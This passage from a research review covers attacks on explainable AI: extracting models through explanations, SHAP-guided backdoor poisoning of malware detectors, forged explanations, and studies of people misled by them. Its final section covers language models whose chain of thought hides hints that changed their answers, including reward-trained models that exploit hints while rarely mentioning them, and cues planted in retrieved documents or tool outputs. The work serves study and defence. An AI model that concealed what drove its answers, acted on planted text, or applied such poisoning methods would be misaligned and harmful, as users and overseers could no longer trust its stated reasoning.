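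Adding noise to explanations has been much less effective against copying. When Yan and colleagues altered the explanations used in one of their attacks, the copies' accuracy changed by only 0.49 points on house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10.

In *AUTOLYCUS*, shifting LIME's thresholds randomly with every query helped the attacker, who tried a wider variety of records and ended up with a better copy of the model. Keeping the same noise for all queries also helped slightly. Stronger noise produced impossible thresholds and damaged the explanations more than it hindered the attack. Adding noise to the training data made no difference, though *AUTOLYCUS* tested only values of ε between 1 and about 1.1. Rounding the model's confidence scores would not affect this attack, because it uses only labels and explanations.

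When a service adds fresh noise to each answer, an attacker can also ask for the same explanation 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the noise to a tenth. The service can prevent this by storing its first answer and repeating it.

Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) built differential privacy into the counterfactual generator. Oksuz and colleagues report that the private counterfactuals reduced the copy's fidelity towards the level an attacker could reach without counterfactuals, while remaining partly useful to applicants. The lender could also return fewer or less varied counterfactuals, but the applicant would then see fewer ways to get her loan.

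### Protecting predictions alone

MemGuard is a defence that slightly changes a model's published confidence scores to mislead membership attacks, but it leaves the explanations unchanged. Liu's team tested their attacks against it and still got AUCs of 0.872 to 0.885 with LIME, SHAP, GradCAM and SmoothGrad.

The logistic model shows how an unaltered explanation can undo such a defence. Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant a probability of 0.99, but the lender publishes 0.8. The gradient given as her explanation is still 0.0099 times the weights, while an applicant exactly at the cut-off has a gradient of 0.25 times the weights. An attacker who compares the two can see that hers is about 4 per cent as large, which fits a probability of either 0.01 or 0.99. Since the lender accepted her, the attacker can conclude that it is 0.99.

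Some of the attacks' remaining success may come from Liu's repeated queries rather than the explanations, because the version without explanations also did well against undefended models. Either way, a service that releases both predictions and explanations has to test them together. Masking the explanations would not stop an attacker who uses only the predictions.

### Query limits and stored reports

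Query limits slow down attacks such as MEGEX, but Aïvodji and colleagues needed only 1,000 queries and could send them all at once, which would leave little for a program that monitors for suspicious sequences to detect. An attacker could also split them across 50 accounts, with 20 queries from each (a Sybil attack). The membership attack by Pawelczyk's team needs one counterfactual per person, so no limit that still allows explanations would prevent it.

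Query limits and monitoring don't protect a stored report, because an attacker who steals it doesn't have to contact the service. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) recommends basing people's access to explanations on their role. For stored reports, Oksuz and colleagues add encryption, time limits on storage and a log of who opened each report. These measures are common for personal data, but a company might not apply them if it thinks an explanation describes its model and not its customer.

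Access controls also can't stop an applicant from forwarding her report to a broker or posting it online. The lender could reduce that risk by putting less in the report, for example by naming the main reasons for the refusal without giving their SHAP values.

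## Tests on malware and intrusion detectors

Attackers who write malware or break into networks want to evade detection, so designers of security classifiers have to expect inputs made to deceive. These inputs may be lists of file properties, program instructions or summaries of network connections, and explainers that work on pictures may do badly on them.

### Comparing explainers

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six explainers on four neural networks that they rebuilt from published designs:

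- Drebin+ detects Android malware from features such as an app's permissions and web addresses.
- Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 properties of the document.
- DAMD detects Android malware from the app's raw instructions, of which there can be 520,000.
- VulDeePecker looks for security flaws in short pieces of C and C++ code.

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation are white-box explainers, while LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are black-box. LEMNA, designed for security work, fits a mixture of linear models around the input, whereas LIME fits a single linear model.

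Warnecke and colleagues judged explainers by six criteria. To measure accuracy, they deleted the highest-ranked features one by one and recorded how quickly the network's score for its original verdict fell. Sparsity is the extent to which feature scores cluster near zero, which matters because an analyst can read only a few features. A complete explainer gives a usable explanation for every input, and a stable one ranks the same features highest each time it runs on the same input. Efficiency is how long the explainer takes to produce an explanation. Robustness means that an attacker cannot change the explanation and the prediction independently of each other.

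| Explainer | Score left after deletions (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Top features shared between runs | Seconds per explanation on the slowest system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | 0.89 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.45 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.03 |
| Gradient | 0.60 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.77 | 35% | 0.74 |
| LEMNA | 0.70 | 0.61 | 29% | 690 |
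| SHAP | 0.82 | 0.76 | 28% | 9 |

"Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security" recommends Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation, or LIME for people without access to the model's internals. The black-box explainers were least stable on DAMD, where two SHAP runs on the same app shared on average less than one of their top 50 instructions. LIME and LEMNA drew only 500 altered copies of each input, far too few to fit a model with hundreds of thousands of terms. Larger samples would probably have helped, but the explanations would have taken even longer to compute.

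The black-box explainers also failed on completeness. They need some altered copies of an app to receive the opposite verdict, but deleting features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. In the Drebin+ data, only 31 per cent of harmless apps had at least 5 per cent of their altered copies flagged as malware. For the rest, the explanation may be all zeros, which doesn't help an analyst who wants to know why a suspicious app got through.

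Warnecke and colleagues concluded from earlier attacks, including those by Dombrowski, Zhang, Slack and their respective colleagues, that none of the six explainers is robust. They ran no attacks of their own, so the ranking applies to inputs not designed to mislead the explainer.

They also tested whether outsiders could use the better explainers by training a copy of the detector on its outputs and explaining the copy. About seven of the copy's top ten features matched the original's for Drebin+, and between five and six matched for Mimicus+.

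### What the detectors had learned

Explanations can show that a detector relies on accidents of its training data. Mimicus+ depended heavily on JavaScript, which occurred in 88 per cent of the malicious documents and about 6 per cent of the harmless ones. JavaScript is a sensible clue, but an attacker could avoid or disguise it. Fonts made Mimicus+ more likely to classify a document as harmless, because 98 per cent of the harmless files had them and only 21 per cent of the malicious ones did, but an attacker could easily add a font to a malicious file.

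Touchscreen support, a launcher entry and permission to use the internet made Drebin+ more likely to classify an app as benign, although all three are common in malware too. The features it used to flag malware were better, and included permission to send text messages, which some malicious apps use to run up charges on premium numbers. VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons and brackets, and its 50-token limit cut off code that a person would need to see.

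DAMD had the best results. In every sample of the GoldDream malware family, the two recommended explainers highlighted the same sequence of instructions, from a function that intercepts text messages and phone calls.

Warnecke and colleagues found these problems by reading the explanations. They did not retrain the detectors without the suspicious features, so it is unclear how much accuracy the detectors would lose on new malware. The method also depends on an analyst who can recognise an accidental clue.

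### Recognising altered inputs

A second defensive use of explanations is to detect attacks. Suppose harmless files pass because of three or four strong features, while a doctored piece of malware passes because fifty minor features each count slightly in its favour. The detector gives both the same verdict, but their SHAP values differ, and a second classifier could learn to tell them apart.

Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, describe two defences that use explanations to detect adversarial inputs. Fidel and colleagues trained a neural network on the inputs' SHAP values, and Tcydenova and colleagues combined LIME with a support vector machine. Kumar and Shanthini instead used information about the features from explanations to guide retraining on adversarial examples.

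Warnecke and colleagues' stability results are a reason for caution, at least when the explainer samples at random. If two LIME runs on the same unaltered file share only a third of their top features, a detector has to distinguish the traces of an attack from the explainer's noise. An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to keep the explanation looking normal. Zhang and colleagues did this with photographs, and Noppel's disguised backdoor evaded SentiNet.

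### Poisoning guided by SHAP

Security companies train many malware detectors on files from shared collections. Anyone can submit files to these collections, and antivirus engines label them. An attacker cannot choose the labels but can submit harmless files that contain a chosen pattern. If the detector learns to associate the pattern with harmless files, the attacker has created a backdoor, and malware with the same pattern may get through.

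Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, used SHAP to choose the pattern. They added up each feature's SHAP values over many files to find the features that most influenced the detector. The table shows the percentage of malware that the poisoned detectors still caught after the pattern was added to it. It includes only malware that the unpoisoned detector had caught, so every figure would be 100 per cent without the attack.

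| Files and detector | Features the attacker could change | Poisoned share of training data | Marked malware still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, boosted decision trees | any (8 used) | 1% | under 3% |
| Windows, neural network | any (32 used) | 1% | 5% |
| Windows, boosted decision trees | 17 | 1% | 56–83% |
| PDF, random forest | 30 | 1.5% | 21% |
| Android, linear classifier | additions to the app's manifest (30 used) | 2% | 43% |

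The rows with a restricted choice of features are the realistic ones, since those changes can be made to actual files. The restriction made the attack on the Windows decision trees much weaker, although Severi and colleagues call the loss from the restriction slight. They regained most of the attack's strength by doubling the number of poisoned files.

The attack doesn't require access to the victim's model. When the attacker could change any feature, a pattern computed on the neural network cut detection by the decision trees by about 82 percentage points. A much weaker attacker had a substitute model and a fifth of the training data, could change only the 17 features, and chose a pattern that blended in with harmless files. This attacker cut detection by about 11 points with 1 per cent poisoning and 40 points with 4 per cent.

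These figures do not isolate SHAP's contribution. Nadeem and colleagues describe one explanation-guided backdoor attack that succeeded up to three times as often as a greedy search without explanations, which suggests that explanations can help an attacker considerably.

Severi and colleagues then tried to clean the training data with an isolation forest, which looks for unusual records. It removed all 6,000 poisoned files when the pattern used influential features without regard to how they normally occur together. It also removed between 11,000 and 15,000 of the 300,000 harmless files, and detection of marked malware returned to above 99 per cent. The filter worked only when it was limited to the 32 most important features. When it used all the features, it found about 1 per cent of the poisoned files, so knowing which features matter helped the defender as well.

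When the pattern copied a combination already common in harmless files, the filter found only about 200 of the 6,000. But this stealthier attack was weaker on Windows files, where the poisoned detectors still caught 83 to 85 per cent of the marked malware before any cleaning.

### Hiding the most important features

*XRand* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence for cloud services that return a SHAP explanation with each verdict. The defence adds up SHAP values over the service's training data to find the k most important features. It then randomly swaps these with features from the next 50 in the ranking, favouring swaps that distort the explanations least. For each query, it slightly adjusts the SHAP values to fit the new order. The service draws the swaps once and keeps them, so an attacker gains nothing by averaging repeated answers.

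They repeated Severi and colleagues' attack with the altered explanations. The attack's success rate against the decision trees, with 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, fell from 77.8 to 10.2 per cent at a privacy budget ε of 1. Its success rate against the neural network fell to 5.3 per cent at ε = 10.

XRand probably degrades explanations for honest users more than the experiments suggest. If k is 10 and the budget of 1 is divided equally, its formula gives each of the ten features at most about a 2 per cent chance of keeping its place. Nguyen and colleagues tested faithfulness by erasing the top 20 per cent of features and measuring the effect on the prediction, and found little difference from ordinary SHAP. But that test erases 470 of the 2,351 features, and XRand reorders only about the top 60 of the overall ranking, so most swapped features would be erased either way. An analyst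 who reads only the top ten could still be seriously misled.

XRand also protects only the explanations that the service releases. It does not alter SHAP values from a substitute model, and Severi and colleagues' attack worked with those too.

Counterfactuals would be even more useful to a malware author, because they would show what to change to get malware past a detector. A lender can give this kind of explanation to a rejected applicant because it is willing to accept her once she makes the change, but a security company still wants to block malware that has been changed. In *Adversarial XAI methods in Cyber Security* (2021), Kuppa and Le-Khac used counterfactuals to copy security classifiers and to infer which records were in the classifiers' training data, without access to the models' internals. An attacker can test new malware on a copied detector without the company seeing the failed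 attempts.

### Forging explanations of security verdicts

In an earlier paper, *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security* (2020), Kuppa and Le-Khac attacked the explanations themselves. They altered inputs from three security datasets to mislead either gradient-based explainers alone or both the explainers and the classifier. According to Mia and Pritom, Kuppa and Le-Khac reported success on at least 97.5 per cent of 1,000 Android samples when they changed only the explanation.

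Mia and Pritom tried to reproduce this attack and five others. They used public data on 235,795 phishing and legitimate websites, 216,352 Windows programs, 9,537 network sessions and 1,140 online shops, some of them fraudulent. Their classifiers were logistic regression, boosted decision trees and two neural networks, with accuracies from 75 to 99.9 per cent. Four of the attacks were meant to hide one chosen feature, and the other two were meant to replace the explanation of a single record, all without changing the prediction.

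| Attack | What the attacker changes | Explainer | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output shuffling | the model's scores | SHAP | phishing, decision trees | use of HTTPS fell from second place to last |
| Slack and colleagues' attack | the model | LIME, SHAP | online shops, neural network | the age of the website's domain left LIME's top five and lost its usual first place in SHAP |
| Makrut | the model | LIME | intrusions, neural network | a failed-login flag fell from first place to third |
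| Biased sampling | SHAP's background records | SHAP | intrusions, logistic regression | the flag's importance changed sign |
| Genetic search | one record | SHAP | malware, logistic regression | almost no change (rank correlation 0.92) |
| Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack | one record | Integrated Gradients | all four datasets, neural network | 8% success on online shops, none elsewhere |

Output shuffling scores the websites without the hidden feature, then swaps the scores of neighbours in the ranking so that sites with the feature rank higher. Only the mildest version hid the feature's influence from SHAP. SHAP revealed it in two versions that swapped scores more aggressively.

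A vendor could have a reason to hide that its phishing detector relies on HTTPS. Every legitimate website in the phishing data used HTTPS and about half of the phishing sites did not, so a detector could score well by relying on this one feature. A customer who checked the explanations for such quirks of the data, as Warnecke and colleagues did, would miss this one if the vendor had forged the explanations.

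Two of the results on intrusion data are weaker than Mia and Pritom's description of the attacks as highly effective suggests. Biased sampling lowered the flag's importance by 200 per cent, which would turn a value of 0.1 into −0.1. This misstates the direction of the effect, but the flag would keep its place in a ranking by absolute size. Makrut left the flag ranked third and lowered the classifier's F1 score from 0.82 to 0.77, which a customer might notice. Mia and Pritom had also derived the flag from another column, the number of failed logins, so hiding the flag concealed little as long as that column was visible.

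Mia and Pritom failed to reproduce Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack, which suggests that the attack is hard to transfer but does not show that the original result was wrong. The 2020 paper came without code, and Mia and Pritom rebuilt the attack from its description, ran it on other data and tried 50 records per dataset. The rebuilt attack was also slow, taking 1.9 to 22 hours for 50 records. The genetic search may have failed partly because it ran for as few as 20 rounds on some models.

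Mia and Pritom mostly illustrate each attack with one example, so their study is better evidence of which attacks can work on security data than of how often they succeed. Attackers who controlled the model, its scores or the background records had some success, but those who could only alter one record had almost none.

*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) presents a network that produces its own explanations, so it needs no separate explainer. Training rewards short explanations as well as correct predictions, though too strong a reward for brevity can remove informative features. The network's tests included attacks on both predictions and explanations, but the paper leaves open whether it would withstand an attack designed specifically against it.

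### Files that must still run

Most of the features that security detectors use don't allow the faint changes that attackers make to photographs. An Android app either requests a permission or does not, so the smallest possible change is to add or remove a request. Warnecke and colleagues add that applying image attacks directly to program code would probably break the program.

Features also depend on one another. If an attacker raises the number of failed logins in a network session from 0 to 3, the flag for failed logins has to change too, or the record describes a session that could not have happened. Attackers on a real network can change only their traffic, not the record of it. They can pad or delay packets, for example, but the traffic must still carry out the attack. Mia and Pritom's two failed attacks ignored such limits. One produced domain names whose length was not a whole number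 of characters, and the other gave some features values far outside their normal range.

Severi and colleagues measured how much these limits hinder an attacker. Most of the 2,351 features in their Windows data came from hash functions, whose outputs are hard to control. Excluding these left 35 features. They also dropped features that depended on several others, such as the total number of sections in a file, which left 17. For each of two detectors, they then tried to mark 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs with the pattern, and ran the results in an isolated test system. Many attempts failed, usually because the file was already larger than the size in the pattern. Every harmless program they marked kept its label, but only 61 to 66 per cent of the marked malware still worked as malware. They estimate that an attacker could use up to 75 per cent of the harmless files and 47 per cent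 of the malicious ones. That is enough for poisoning, which needs only a small share of the training data.

A malware author can make larger changes than someone who alters a photograph, because nobody looks at the file and the program only has to keep working. Adding material is usually safe. Severi and colleagues' Android attack only added lines to the app's manifest, and Noppel's hid malicious apps by adding web addresses that the apps never used. A detector could ignore everything that an attacker can safely add, but it would then lose many of the permissions and addresses that help it recognise malware.

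## Studies of people shown manipulated explanations

A forged explanation does harm only if somebody believes it. In most experiments so far, researchers judged attacks only by a distance measure or a ranking and did not show the results to auditors, analysts or customers. A few researchers have shown people misleading explanations and recorded their reactions, and others have studied how people use unmanipulated ones.

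### A bail model that hides race and gender

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether law students would approve a biased bail model after reading a misleading summary of it. Their data covered about 32,000 defendants whom American state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Defendants counted as risky if they had fled or committed another crime.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of the 37 features in the data a bail model should use. All the students rejected race and gender. The features they most wanted were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the features the students most wanted. The model was a set of if-then rules and was 83 per cent accurate. One rule classed African American men who didn't pay rent as risky.

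A search program then generated three summaries of this model, also as if-then rules. It looked for rules that closely matched the model's predictions while including or leaving out chosen features. Such rules exist because other features partly reveal a defendant's race and gender. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one summary, and answered yes or no when asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

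| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail history and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First summary | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second summary | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third summary | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so 9.1 per cent is probably one student out of 11. Even so, a gap between 9 and 88 per cent is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between 70 and 88 per cent could be due to one or two students. The students' reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the rules. As in the fairwashing experiments, explanations with high fidelity still misled people.

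The students were better stand-ins for real users than random members of the public, though only 16 of the 47 claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions. They could judge the model only from one set of rules, whereas a regulator could also have compared its decisions by race.

### Reversed labels on film reviews

In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) gave people a task whose answers they could check themselves. A classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and GradCAM highlighted the words that supported the label. In the altered versions, the researchers reversed the label and highlighted the words that supported the false label. One sample review praises a film and complains only about a miscast actor, so a reader could see that the label "negative" was wrong.

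Schneider and colleagues recruited 200 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person saw 25 labelled reviews, a random mix of truthful and altered ones, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the label was correct. They excluded people who spent less than five seconds per question or always gave the same answer, which left 140 people and 3,500 answers.

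Average agreement was 3.74 for truthful versions and 3.58 for altered ones (p = 0.008), so people leaned towards accepting false labels almost as much as true ones. Schneider and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations can fool people, although a crowd can detect them collectively. They report averages but no deception rate, so the experiment doesn't show how often an individual was fooled.

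The difference may also be small because the classifier was right about only 87 per cent of reviews, so about one in eight reversed labels was probably correct. Allowing for this would increase the difference only from 0.16 to about 0.22 points.

Inattention is a more serious problem. The sample review has nearly 120 words, too many to read properly in five seconds, so the filter may have kept many people who barely looked at the text. The experiment also had no group that saw the labels without highlighting. People may have accepted the false labels because they trusted the classifier or wanted to finish quickly, rather than because the highlighted words persuaded them.

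Schneider and colleagues also trained programs to detect altered explanations. Accuracy rarely exceeded 60 per cent on very slight alterations, where guessing would give 50, but exceeded 90 per cent on strong ones. The programs learned from labelled examples of deception, which a customer of a dishonest company would not have.

### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a language model wrote short justifications for right and wrong answers to exam questions in subjects from medicine to law. The 205 participants each saw 40 answers, 30 of them wrong. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based their rating on.

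When participants said they had relied on the explanation, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. Fan and colleagues treat this small gap as their main result, but it exaggerates the danger. A participant who knew enough to spot an error would probably say she had relied on her own knowledge, so her rating would be excluded from this comparison. When participants said they had relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all ratings, trust was 0.37 points lower for wrong answers.

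On easy questions, participants trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76). People are therefore easiest to mislead when they can't check the answer, and they often want an explanation because they can't check it.

Fan and colleagues found that the most persuasive justifications cited statistics or publications in a neutral tone, while flattery and sympathy generally worked less well. But their study had no group that saw answers without justifications, so they couldn't measure how much trust the justifications added.

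### Over-reliance without an attacker

People can also draw wrong conclusions from explanations that no one has manipulated. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanation tools on the Adult Income data. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

Kaur and colleagues built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38, the average, for a tenth of the people who earned more than $50,000. This imitates a common way of filling in missing values, and it made the model's predictions jump at age 38. The tools displayed the jump correctly, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One participant saw that age 38 had the largest positive influence, admitted not knowing why, and decided that it "makes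 sense".

Participants noticed an average of about 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted SHAP because it was popular and publicly available. Two participants made little use of the tools because the charts didn't explain enough.

These results make explanations seem less dependable as a defense. Warnecke and colleagues found several accidental clues in malware detectors by reading explanations, but they were specialists looking for faults. The data scientists were also professionals, and most of them either missed an obvious fault or found an innocent reason for it. An attacker may therefore not need to make a manipulated explanation flawless. Eleven people from one company is too small and narrow a sample to establish how common this is, but Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which practitioners and lay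 users misused or over-trusted explanation tools.

### Security analysts and alerts

Analysts in a security operations centre decide which of a large number of automated alerts to investigate. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI system's recommendations to these analysts. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives.

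| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Mental workload (0–100) | Stated trust (0–100) | Decisions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Two or three sentences of text | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Confidence bar, with text on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

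Each percentage of correct decisions is based on 96 decisions, so participants made about 17 more correct decisions with the best display than with the worst. The difference between the best two was not statistically significant. Text was the quickest to use, but Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Counterfactuals took longer and required the most effort, partly because participants could move sliders to see what would change the recommendation.

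Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it measures how much people trusted the system, not whether they trusted it only when it was right. The study doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were correct. Participants may have done better because they checked the recommendations more carefully, or because they followed them more often. If they followed them more often, a forged explanation could do more damage in the best display than in the worst. None of the explanations was deliberately false, and no group worked without explanations. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and recommends larger trials in real operations centres.

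*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selects the most relevant information about each network alert. The 13 participants were not security analysts, and only one had used an intrusion detection system before. Each classified four alerts with all the information shown and four with only the assistant's selection. With the selection, correct answers rose from 34 out of 52 (65.4 per cent) to 45 (86.5 per cent), and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. Participants used SHAP explanations in both conditions, so the gain probably came from showing them less information.

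Participants' trust in the explanations did not rise as their accuracy improved (it went from 5.23 to 4.95), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the improvement. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* is one of several works that distinguish trust from reliance. The distinction also matters for the bail study, because participants faced no consequences for approving a hypothetical model.

Larger claims about analysts have weak support. Oriaro and Mishra (2025), in *Improving cybersecurity through explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed 169 studies and report that explanations increased trust by 40 per cent and made incident responses 30 to 40 per cent faster. But they give their starting number of records as 1,247 in one place and 1,641 in another. They also attribute the trust figure to 52 studies, although they count only 42 that tested anything on practitioners. *Decision-Aware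 Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) calls studies of how trust signals affect analysts' decisions "scant".

### Second explanations, warnings and training

A second explanation can help if it reveals what the first one hid. Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six students who had not taken part in their main test use a program to explore the bail model through several explanations. The students could ask, for instance, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, compared with 88 per cent of those who saw the most misleading summary. The sample was very small, however, and the program gave accurate answers, whereas a company that controlled such a program could make its answers misleading.

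When Singh and colleagues let participants switch between the assistant's selection and the full information, accuracy fell back to 65.4 per cent and the time per alert rose to 183 seconds. Everyone answered correctly on easy alerts, where the two views agreed. On difficult alerts, the views could point to different answers, and participants didn't know which to believe. Each set included one difficult alert that was a false positive. Seven of the 13 participants had classified it correctly with the selection alone, but nobody did with both views. This condition always came last and used the same four alerts, so fatigue or harder alerts may explain part of the drop. Even so, people who are given two conflicting explanations need a way to decide between them.

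There is less evidence on warnings. Lakkaraju and Bastani told their student participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, and most of those who saw a summary without race and gender trusted the model anyway. Since every student received this warning, the experiment can't show whether it had any effect. The warning also gave them no reason to suspect deliberate deception. None of the three studies of misleading explanations compared people who had been told that an explanation might be false with people who had not.

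Researchers have a practical reason not to warn participants about the manipulation, because a warning can change the behaviour they want to observe. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), for example, the experimenters told participants that all the explanations came from an AI, although people had written some of them, and corrected this afterwards. But auditors know that a company may lie to them, so experiments on unsuspecting volunteers may overstate how easily auditors would be fooled. On the other hand, an analyst with hundreds of alerts to clear may be less careful than a volunteer with only four to review.

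A test of warnings would have to include truthful explanations too. If a warning lowered the share of people who believe false explanations from 80 to 60 per cent, and did the same for true ones, people would be more suspicious of all explanations, including a bank's honest ones, but no better at telling which were true.

Education might help, but the evidence is only a correlation. In Fan and colleagues' study, people with a bachelor's or master's degree trusted wrong answers nearly 0.6 points less than right ones, compared with 0.19 points less for people with less formal education. The more educated group also relied more on what they already knew, which would help with exam questions. But an auditor can't work out which features a hidden model uses from knowing the law or the subject.

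## Explanations given by language models

A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, explains a decision in ordinary words. A bank that assessed loans with a language model could show this text to a refused applicant, and it would be much easier to read than a list of SHAP values. But the model generates its reasoning like all its other text, by predicting one *token* (a word or piece of a word) after another, and that process does not guarantee that the stated reasons are the real ones.

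Many researchers rely on chain-of-thought text anyway. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought. It classed 21.7 per cent as relying on the reasoning text to show how a model worked or that it was safe. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 40 per cent (14 of 35). These estimates are rough. The paper's first version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), put the share for autonomous systems at 63 per cent (17 of 27), while the 2026 version puts it at 38 per cent (14 of 37).

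### The hint experiment

Nobody can list everything that influenced a language model's answer, so experimenters add one influence themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The experimenters then measure the share of these switches in which the model's stated reasoning includes its use of the hint.

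Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent because the models followed this pattern. The models' written reasoning contained no mention of the pattern, only arguments for the wrong answers.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When Chen's team rewarded models during training for exploiting hints, the models used them more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

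Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, including Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5. Across 498 questions, the hints changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and in 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Model size made little difference to the rate.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the figure from Chen's team. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his criterion for an acknowledgement was broader. The criterion matters, because Young got very different results when he scored the same cases in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for phrases such as "professor said", and three language models judged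 the cases where it found none.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
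| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A phrase search also counts reasoning that mentions the professor, dismisses his opinion and then arrives at his answer anyway. This may explain much of the gap in the second row. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human judgements, so it is unclear which is more accurate.

All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young summarises, found that DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Experiments with wrong hints may therefore overstate how often reasoning text discloses correct ones.

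### Cues in retrieved documents

An attacker can rarely rewrite a user's question, but might be able to plant text in an email, web page or file that the model retrieves. If the planted text changes the model's answer but its reasoning doesn't mention the text, the attacker has carried out an explanation-preserving attack, as Zhang and colleagues did with altered photographs.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested whether the source of a cue affects what a model mentions in its reasoning. The cues were signs of a person's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics, and the questions included how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each cue appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output, and either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from raw material such as a browsing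 history. The researchers then checked whether the model stated in its reasoning that it had decided to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the cue.

They ran the test on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Every model recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and also when it had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Instructing them to name the sources of relevant information narrowed the gap for seven models, but sometimes only because they more often tailored their output to cues in the user's message without recording it.

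Some of the answers counted as unrecorded tailoring may have matched the cue by chance. Each preference had two sides, and 43 to 58 per cent of the answers that Gema and colleagues counted matched the cue, depending on the condition. They excluded questions on which the model took a firm position without a cue. But the model could still match the cue by chance when it took a position for some other reason, and its reasoning would then have no influence from the cue to record. If tool cues influenced the answers less, chance matches would make up a larger share of the matching answers and account for part of the gap.

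### Omissions and false reasons

An explanation that leaves out a hint may still be right about everything else. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. They repeated the experiment on three small models and found that at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. They then tested those chains in other ways.

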